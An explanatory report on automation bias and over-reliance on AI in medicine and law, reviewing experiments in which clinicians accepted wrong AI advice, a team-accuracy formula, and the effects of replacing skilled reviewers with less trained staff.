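# Over-reliance on AI in medicine and law: automation bias and the replacement of skilled staff by less skilled staff with AI

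## What is automation bias, and why does it matter who checks the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists studying pilots named it in the 1990s, and later researchers found it in nurses, radiologists and others who review what a computer proposes. It matters in medicine and law because AI systems now produce diagnoses, summaries, letters and legal drafts that a person should check before anyone acts on them. Many of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer questions or write drafts in ordinary language. Some employers and governments want the checking done by people with less training than the doctors or lawyers who used to do the work.

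*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the US patient safety publication PSQH, describes a simple case of automation bias that did not involve AI. A prescriber had ordered Dilantin, an anti-seizure drug, for a hospital patient. In the ordering software, a member of the pharmacy staff mistakenly accepted diltiazem, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The handwritten entry on the patient's medication record was correct, and a nurse had countersigned it. The nurse who fetched the dose from the ward's automated dispensing cabinet noticed that the screen and the record did not match, but trusted the screen. The patient swallowed 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem. Staff discovered the mistake the next morning, when the patient's blood pressure and pulse had dropped.

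### The terms

The nurse made a commission error, which is acting on a wrong recommendation from the machine. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. A doctor makes one by ordering ten times the usual dose and assuming the order is fine because the dose-checking software gives no warning. Both terms come from aviation research, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) still defines them the same way for clinicians who work with AI.

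Automation complacency, a related idea, means watching a machine less often or less carefully because one expects it to be right. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that highly reliable systems are the most likely to cause it, since a reviewer who almost never finds an error stops looking hard for one. The nurse at the cabinet looked, saw the conflict and settled it in the screen's favour, and so was not complacent in this sense. In practice the two overlap, and an experiment that records only whether the wrong answer was accepted can't distinguish them.

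Over-reliance means following machine advice that is wrong. Automation bias is only one of its causes. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term "over-reliance" can suggest a mistaken account of why people err, and so lead to remedies that fail. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. This objection is especially strong when the reviewer knows little about the subject. Someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one will follow wrong advice even if they don't trust the machine too much, and a course on automation bias won't help them.

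Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting or ignoring correct machine advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

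### From the cockpit to the clinic

Engineers and psychologists worked most of this out for aircraft, ships and factories. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms. Designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is, so most warnings turn out to be false and people stop heeding them. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for how people will then perform, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. A reviewer of AI output can easily end up in such a role. In *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues noted that research had often found both misuse and disuse among operators.

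Many later claims rest on an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the fullest account of what appears to be the same study. Eighty students worked at a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a computer that announced events and told them how to respond. These students were clearly told that the gauges and the map were always right and that the computer was sometimes wrong.

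Out of 100 events, the computer failed to flag six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (about 65%), even though a gauge or map on the same display contradicted them. They didn't think the computer was infallible. When asked afterwards, they guessed on average that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

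Trained pilots did no better than students at a desktop computer when the machine raised a false alarm. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. They had been reminded before the flight that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all shut the engine down, yet on a questionnaire after the flight they said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

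Medicine adopted the concept as hospitals bought decision support software, which gives professionals a recommendation, warning or draft but leaves the decision to them. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on health care. They found that decision support mostly improved performance, but that people often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. PSQH, quoting this group's work, reports that clinicians gave up their own correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time, and that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. The 26% is a relative increase, so a clinician who errs in 20 cases out of 100 without advice would err in about 25 with wrong advice.

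These numbers are much lower than the 65% from the flight simulator, but they measure something different. The 6% to 11% covers only clinicians who had already reached the right answer and then dropped it. It leaves out everyone who never formed a view of their own, and it seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the software was right. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software for planning cancer treatment, cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6% of cases.

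*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received drugs they did not need in 10% of cases. Van Zyl reports a later randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art LLM also showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong.

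### What a reviewer adds

AHRQ describes a change in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, a "final filter" between the machine and the patient. How much good the filter does depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which its output is right. Let *r* be the reviewer's accuracy when the AI is right. And let *c* be the catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects. Then

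team accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Under-reliance lowers *r*, because the reviewer spoils answers that were fine. Over-reliance lowers *c*.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and its reviewer keeps 98% of its right answers and corrects 40% of its wrong ones. In 100 cases, the AI gets 90 right, of which the reviewer keeps 88.2, and 10 wrong, of which the reviewer corrects 4. Together they are right 92.2% of the time. If the reviewer alone would be right 85% of the time, the AI has helped a good deal, even though the reviewer leaves 60% of its errors uncorrected.

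Now give the same reviewer an AI that is right only 70% of the time. The right answers contribute 68.6 and the repaired ones 12, so the team scores 0.806, worse than the reviewer alone. Nothing about the reviewer has changed. Setting the formula equal to the solo score *h* and solving for *a* gives the point at which the AI stops helping:

*a* = (*h* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

With *h* at 0.85, this comes to 0.45 / 0.58, or about 0.78. A reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would gain from any AI that was right more than about 28% of the time, while one who caught only 10% would need an AI that was right more than 85% of the time.

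So AI can bring a net gain despite automation bias, depending on how accurate it is on the cases at hand. A tool may have an accuracy of 0.90 in its developer's test but could drop to 0.70 in a clinic whose patients are older or describe their symptoms in another language, and the clinic may have no way of noticing.

The flight-simulator experiment fits the formula closely. The computer was right on 88 of the 100 events, so *a* is 0.88. The aided students responded correctly to 83.03 of those 88, so *r* is about 0.944. They dealt correctly with 5.64 of the 12 events that the computer got wrong, so *c* is 0.47. This last figure is slightly high because Skitka counted any response to the silent events as a catch. Together these give an overall score of 0.887, compared with 0.837 for the students without a computer.

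The group with the automation bias therefore did better overall. This is easy to miss because Skitka and colleagues write in the abstract of their published paper that participants without automation outperformed those who had it. In the NASA report, that is true only of the six events the computer missed. On the other 88, the unaided students were well behind, with 71.85 correct. A person's view of automation can depend on which result they heard about. The overall gain also does not help anyone harmed by a machine error, since the unaided students noticed nearly all of those six events.

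The three quantities are not independent. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of prescribing software, notes that more accurate automation is known to produce more automation bias, so reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves. Whether this cancels the improvement depends on how large the improvement is. In the invented example, raising *a* from 0.90 to 0.91 leaves the team worse off if the reviewer relaxes so much that *c* falls below about 0.34. If *a* rises to 0.95, the team scores 0.931 even when the reviewer catches no errors, but the reviewer then only does harm, since the AI alone would have scored 0.95.

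The formula also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a needless follow-up appointment, so a team can raise its score while making more fatal errors.

### Substitution

In health and legal services, substitution means giving the work of more highly trained staff to less trained staff, here with AI support. A nurse might take over consultations from a doctor, or a paralegal might prepare documents that a lawyer used to prepare. *What do technology and AI mean for the future of work* (2023), by the Health Foundation, a British health charity, uses "substituting" in another common sense, to describe technology that replaces a human worker in a task because it does the task about as well, or well enough. This report uses the term for work that passes from one person to another.

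The AI's accuracy on a given set of cases is the same whoever reads its output, but *r* and *c* depend on the reader. There is good reason to think that replacing skilled staff with less skilled staff lowers *c* more than *r*, because agreeing with a right answer takes little knowledge, while correcting a wrong one requires recognizing the error and knowing the right answer. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) makes this point about surgeons in training. An experienced surgeon can test a recommendation against years of cases, while a trainee may rely on it to frame the case in the first place.

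*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its errors, so neither of the last two rates would carry over to a working clinic. But the pattern is consistent with expertise mattering most when the AI is wrong. Even the least experienced readers were radiologists, whereas many proposals to replace skilled staff would have someone with far less training check the AI.

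A catch rate depends on more than the reviewer's knowledge, as a case from London shows. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to an eye screening for diabetics. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but Annie, an AI tool that drafts summaries of incoming documents for doctors' practices, had produced a record with type 2 diabetes, probable heart disease and a list of drugs. It had also attributed the document to a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A clinician must review the output of tools in this regulatory class before it enters the record. In this case, the reviewer was a medical summariser, who condenses documents for patients' files. According to a doctor who spoke for the health service, the summariser noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original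 version. This counts as a miss in the formula because *c* includes only errors that are corrected. The false diagnosis stayed on file until the man came in for a routine blood test, where a nurse doubted it and he confirmed that he was not diabetic.

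## How often do doctors accept wrong advice from AI?

The London case shows how a false diagnosis can get past a reviewer, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. Researchers mostly estimate the rate by giving doctors vignettes (written descriptions of cases, usually fictitious) and controlling what the AI gets wrong. In three experiments reported since 2023, wrong advice led doctors to miss between about a sixth and just over a third of the answers they would otherwise have got right. Comparable figures from everyday practice are scarce.

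### A biased model and its explanations

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in JAMA on an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two vignettes unaided and then six with an AI model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

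Three of the six AI vignettes used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The other three used a standard model, which was reasonably accurate.

The clinicians made the right judgement 73.0% of the time unaided, 75.9% with the standard model and 61.7% with the biased model. The drop with the biased model came mostly from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Each judgement was whether a condition was present, so guessing would have scored about 50%, and the biased model removed about half of the clinicians' advantage over guessing. Tiredness could explain part of the drop, because the unaided vignettes always came first, but not much of it, because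 the same clinicians scored higher with the standard model than unaided.

Regulators had hoped that explanations would help clinicians spot a faulty model. Half of the participants therefore saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray on which the model had based its prediction. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted features unrelated to the illness, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered these explanations obvious and expected participants to notice the problem. Accuracy with the heatmap was 63.9%, only 2.3 percentage points higher than without it (95% confidence interval: −2.7 to 7.2). Many participants may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds were unaware that an AI model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

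### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

In Jabbour's study, the clinicians had no special training in AI, and the model gave ratings rather than written reasoning. Qazi and colleagues tested AI-trained doctors using a chatbot in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026). The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

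Physicians given recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for the others, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. The researchers also report an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), estimated with a statistical model that allows for other influences on the scores.

The percentages measure points earned, not how often physicians accepted wrong advice. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, lists points for three plausible diagnoses, for findings that support or oppose each one, for the top diagnosis, and for up to three sensible next steps. A physician who copied a wrong diagnosis could still earn some of these points. An easier measure to interpret is how often the physician's top diagnosis was right, which was 90.5% of cases without planted errors and 76.1%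 of cases with them.

These averages understate the effect of each wrong recommendation, because only three of the second group's six vignettes contained a planted error. If the physicians in that group matched the other group's 90.5% on the three sound vignettes, they must have named the right diagnosis in about 61.7% of the flawed ones to average 76.1%. (The match with Jabbour's 61.7% is a coincidence.) They would then have lost about a third of the diagnoses they would have got right with sound advice. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% never saw the errors and were otherwise similar, the drop among those who did see them was about 41 points rather than 29.

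Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7 in the other group. One would expect this if some errors misled physicians completely and others not at all. With 22 physicians in each group and six cases, the size of the effect is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Every participant had taken 20 hours of training, which did not prevent physicians from being misled, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group.

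### Is this automation bias, or just bad information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the result resembles the known effect of any inaccurate information. On this view, a wrong diagnosis from a colleague or in a referral letter would also have misled the physicians, so the trial provides little evidence about AI in particular. Older research somewhat supports the objection. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review of AI in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, cites a study in which physicians were more likely to accept correct diagnostic suggestions than to reject incorrect ones.

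The trial was not designed to settle this. According to its registration, both groups had access to ChatGPT, and the only intended difference between them was the planted errors. Neither group received wrong advice from a person or worked without advice.

The trial did not include a third group that received the same flawed recommendations under the name of a senior doctor. If such a group had also scored 73%, the trial would have measured how easily physicians follow bad advice from any source, and "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the effect. If it had scored 80%, the further drop to 73% would come from something specific to the machine. The group might even have scored below 73%. A course on the weaknesses of LLMs makes sense as a remedy if doctors trust machines too much, but it may do little if they follow any well-written recommendation.

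Testing whether wrong advice leaves doctors worse off than no advice would require a group without advice. The comparison group's 84.9% includes whatever help ChatGPT gave when it was right. By the same arithmetic as before, the physicians scored about 62% on the flawed cases, or 23 points lower. If they would have scored 75% on their own, about 10 of those points are missing help and only the other 13 are harm from the errors. If they would have scored 65%, about 20 points are missing help. Rodman and Zwaan argue for this kind of comparison more generally in a 2026 essay. *Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises the essay as calling for evaluations of whether a clinician working with AI performs better than one reasoning alone.

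Jabbour's experiment included unaided vignettes, so its 11-point loss is real harm. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports a newer study in which radiologists also worked unaided, reading 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and flagged something harmless in another 14. Where the AI had missed the cancer, radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they find) was 32% higher without AI. If that figure is relative, radiologists with AI found about three of these cancers for every four they found without it.

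Doctors can perform worse with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It is still unclear whether wrong AI advice affects them more than wrong human advice does, but the answer makes no difference to a patient. For a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system, the comparison with unaided doctors matters more.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Vignettes usually end with the diagnosis, but doctors in practice often find out what happened to the patient. This feedback might teach them over time to rely less on a bad system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited through an online survey platform.

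Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well whether or not patients were labelled highly sensitive to it. Of the patients who received it, 70% recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not. Physicians nevertheless gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. At these rates, each physician withheld the drug from about ten more patients in the low-sensitivity group than in the high-sensitivity group. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five patients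 per physician stayed ill because of the label.

Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians gave 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients, for whom the AI had recommended the drug, and an almost exactly right 51 for the others. They may have overrated the drug for the highly sensitive patients partly because they left only about three of those 30 patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recovered on their own.

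This explanation fits the second experiment less well. The drug in that experiment had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. They left about 19 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated and could see most of them recover, but still concluded that the drug was moderately effective. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment because it often occurs together with recovery, even if recovery is just as common without it.

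After seeing all 60 outcomes, physicians in the first experiment still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5. They gave no rating beforehand, so their trust may have fallen from a higher level, and physicians in the second experiment gave no ratings at all. The ratings did not predict how often physicians gave the drug, so a physician who called the AI unreliable could have followed its labels as closely as one who trusted it. Similarly, the pilots shut down an engine in response to a type of warning that they later described as insufficient.

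The physicians had some excuse for deferring to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, had no patient histories, and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors also learn to work within established classifications and to depart from them only for good reason. Vinas and colleagues concede that their results can't fully separate bias from sensible deference under these conditions. But deference explains the treatment decisions better than it explains the ratings, because the physicians had seen 60 outcomes by the time they rated the drug and could have judged it on those alone.

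The experiments also bear on the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. In 2025, the group that ran these experiments had already given the task to anonymous internet users, without explicitly saying that the classification came from an AI, and had found the same pattern. Both the participants and the label differed, so this is not a controlled comparison between machine and other advice. But the results give no sign that the effect depends on people believing the advice comes from an AI.

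### Errors that the model made by itself

Jabbour, Qazi and Vinas deliberately introduced the AI's mistakes in their experiments. Real mistakes may be easier to spot if they are absurd, or harder if they occur on questions that doctors also find difficult. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a preprint from August, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) let an LLM make its own errors. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a multiple-choice question, and displays the passages it used. In the study with doctors, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

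The 46 participants, all physicians working in dermatology, came from 21 countries. For each of 16 questions, they chose an answer unaided, saw CORA's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

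The published counts are enough to calculate the three quantities in the team-accuracy formula. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so *a* is 0.875. The physicians' final answers were right in 577 of those 644, so *r* is about 0.90. CORA was wrong in the other 92, and the physicians' final answers were right in 31 of those, so the catch rate *c* is 0.34.

Before they saw CORA's answer, the physicians had been right in 48 of those 92 decisions. They kept 31 of these right answers and gave up 17, or 35%. In the other 44 decisions, both the physician and CORA were wrong, and no physician moved to the right answer. Automation bias can therefore explain only part of the low catch rate, the 17 abandoned answers. Without CORA's answers, the physicians would have been right in 52% of the 92 decisions, well below their overall 70.8%, because CORA tended to fail on questions that were hard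 for them too.

In six decisions, physicians dropped a right answer even though CORA agreed with it. People sometimes change their minds for no good reason, so a few of the 17 losses might have happened without the wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues can't say how many, because they had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

When CORA was wrong, physicians were much more likely to keep the right answer if they thought its sources didn't support what it said. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they judged that no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look verified even though it doesn't show that the answer is correct. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the sources experimentally, and physicians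 rated them only after seeing CORA's answer. Some may have found the answer convincing first and then read the sources charitably. The proportions are also rough because this part of the analysis covers only 48 decisions.

Chanda and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on CORA somewhat selectively, since they resisted wrong advice about as often as they adopted right advice. They take automation bias to mean almost no resistance to wrong advice. That is a very strict test, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator, whose behaviour helped to define the term, resisted about a third of the wrong instructions.

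### From vignettes to patients

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than any hospital would tolerate. Jabbour's clinicians saw a biased model in half of their AI vignettes, and Qazi's second group saw planted errors in half of its cases. In the breast-screening study, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a 2021 trial in Japan in which the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses lacked the right one in 8 of 16 vignettes. Researchers use such high error rates because a physician who read six vignettes would probably never see an error if the AI were wrong only once in 100 cases.

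A high error rate doesn't invalidate the results, but it does mean that the overall averages say little about practice. It is better to take the effects of good and bad advice separately and combine them at a realistic rate. In Jabbour's experiment, the standard model added 2.9 points to unaided accuracy and the biased model took away 11.3. If a share *p* of cases came with biased predictions, the average change would be

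2.9 × (1 − *p*) − 11.3 × *p*

This equals zero when *p* is about 0.20. Clinicians would lose 4.2 points on average if predictions were biased in half of all cases, and gain about 2.2 if they were biased in one case out of 20. The experiment is often cited as a warning about AI, but its results also imply that a model that rarely fails would help. If the failures were mostly in one group of patients, such as those over 80, that group would bear the losses while others received the gains.

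The sum assumes that clinicians respond to a wrong prediction in the same way however rare errors are. But participants who see errors in half of the cases may grow suspicious, while clinicians who rarely see errors in practice can become complacent, so the experiments may underestimate over-reliance in practice. The study of 27 radiologists described earlier offers some support for this. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced readers fell much further than in any of the experiments above. However, the task and the advice also differed, so the early run of correct answers may not be the cause. An experiment that gave similar doctors the same errors at different rates would test this directly.

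Vignettes differ from practice in other ways, which don't all bias the results in the same direction. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order another test, and has more to lose from a mistake. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians who received diagnostic advice on eight cases, notes that a web-based tool can't reproduce the risk of a real decision or the discussion between colleagues. But study participants usually have time to think, and in an editorial on Jabbour's paper, Rohan Khera and colleagues expected the usual time pressure on clinicians to make errors from automation bias worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to real consultations by giving physicians spoken AI suggestions while they interviewed a simulated patient. It notes that most randomised evidence comes from static text or structured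 tasks.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that studies concentrate too much on trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task, and so often fail to capture when the AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor might ignore a system's prediction of pneumonia but still benefit if it draws attention to the sickest patients sooner. An experiment that counts only accepted and rejected predictions would not measure this benefit.

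There is little data on errors that reached real patients. The study of heart tracings that a computer had misread is one of the few that traced the errors through to patients receiving drugs they didn't need. *Black Box Warning* also cites research on electronic prescribing in which incorrect alerts increased prescribing errors overall. Both examples involve older decision-support software rather than LLMs.

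One real-world trial of an LLM is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot called PreA with those of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. They consider this strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the LLM's assessments.

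The analysis is weaker evidence about whether doctors accept wrong advice. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians, their notes would look alike whether or not they copied from it. And if it was wrong in a few cases out of 100, physicians could have followed it every time without changing the overall pattern enough for the analysis to detect. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to identify the cases where the AI was wrong and check what the doctor did in each. This can be done for heart tracings, because a specialist can read the same tracing again later. It is much harder for a diagnosis from a conversation, where the right answer may depend on a question that nobody asked.

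## Who defers to the machine, and why?

Some proposed causes of automation bias, such as a heavy workload, would affect any reviewer. Others, such as lacking the knowledge to doubt an answer, would mainly affect people with less training. A nurse or paralegal who takes over checking the AI's answers from a doctor or lawyer takes on the workload without the same knowledge, so both kinds of cause could affect them.

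### Attention and effort

People with several tasks may turn their attention to the ones the machine isn't handling. The students in Skitka's flight simulator, for instance, had to keep a target centred while the computer announced events for them. AHRQ notes that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure or high workload. It also notes the irony that hospitals often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' workload, but clinicians may only get that benefit by reviewing the output less carefully.

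A small experiment in Munich suggests that radiologists can read scans faster with AI without accepting more errors. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on 20 MRI scans. Each read every scan with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. The AI had raised a false alarm on half of the scans. With AI, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The three most experienced readers saved 23% of their time and the three residents, still in specialist training, saved 28%, but the false alarms significantly changed only the residents' judgements.

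Checking an answer also takes effort, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. The chest X-ray experiment in *Do as AI say* fits this pattern. Wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays that tested known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. But a physician who doesn't know that readers often miss disease there has no reason to look again, so physicians who seem reluctant to check may not know where to look.

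People can also ignore good advice when it takes effort to use. *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* (Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler) describes an online game in which clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with different kinds of AI support. A list of probabilities for each diagnosis improved their accuracy, but a display of similar images did not. The images took more time and thought to use, and the clinicians increasingly ignored them.

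### Rare errors

Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the gradual onset of complacency with a reliable system. Complacency develops differently depending on the kind of error the system makes. Kim and colleagues put the prevalence of brain aneurysms at about 2%. Suppose an AI detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, it would raise 19 true alarms and 98 false ones, and miss one aneurysm. A radiologist would soon learn to doubt its alarms, but could work for a long time without coming across a miss.

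Many of the radiologists in Munich assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and they weren't very worried about aneurysms it might overlook. Some also said that having the software encouraged complacency. The experiment focused on false alarms, so it can't show whether they would have caught an aneurysm the software missed. It also didn't vary how often the AI was wrong, which a test of falling vigilance would require.

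### The first answer seen

Anchoring means starting from the first answer one sees and moving too little from it. *Do as AI say* proposes anchoring, together with a tendency to search for evidence that fits the suggested diagnosis, as an explanation for its results. Doctors typically look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, whereas software can show them its answer before they have formed a view.

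Unlike the ChatGPT trial in Pakistan, the same experiment tested whether physicians respond differently to advice they think comes from a machine and advice they think comes from a person. Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with written advice, which was right for six cases and wrong for two. All of the advice came from human experts, but half of the physicians were told that it came from an AI and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this didn't protect them from being misled when it was wrong.

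This supports the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that doctors follow bad advice from any source. It isn't conclusive, because the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and a short diagnosis labelled "AI" is not much like a conversation with an LLM.

Anchoring can't be the whole explanation either. The dermatologists who used CORA committed to an answer before they saw the system's, and they still gave up about a third of the correct answers that it contradicted. Forming a view first may help, but a wrong answer from the system can still often change that view.

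### Fluent text

LLMs write confident, well-organised prose whether or not the content is right. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, some participants named this fluency as a possible source of bias. Three recalled a case in which an LLM's output risked strongly influencing them. Trainees also thought the risk was higher in general practice, where doctors cover a very wide range of problems and often have no colleague to ask.

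Experimental evidence that fluent answers make people defer to AI is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* cites opinion pieces and surveys for the warning that fluent output leads beginners to accept answers too early. Automation bias also occurs without fluent prose. The radiologists in Kim's study saw markings on a scan, and the physicians in Vinas's experiments saw only a label. A direct test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis either as a single line or as a polished paragraph of reasoning.

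### Does expertise protect?

The best-known comparison of experts and novices is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues described earlier. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to Inside Precision Medicine. The table shows the experiment's results beside those of the Munich study. For the Munich study, it gives how often readers were certain that a spot falsely flagged by the AI was not an aneurysm.

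| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right (Dratsch and colleagues) | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | False alarms dismissed with certainty, read without AI (Kim and colleagues) | False alarms dismissed with certainty, read with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Medium | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In Dratsch's experiment, suggestions that were too high pulled inexperienced readers further from the truth than they pulled the other two groups. Low self-confidence may be part of the reason. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at a median of two. It is reasonable for someone with those beliefs to follow the AI.

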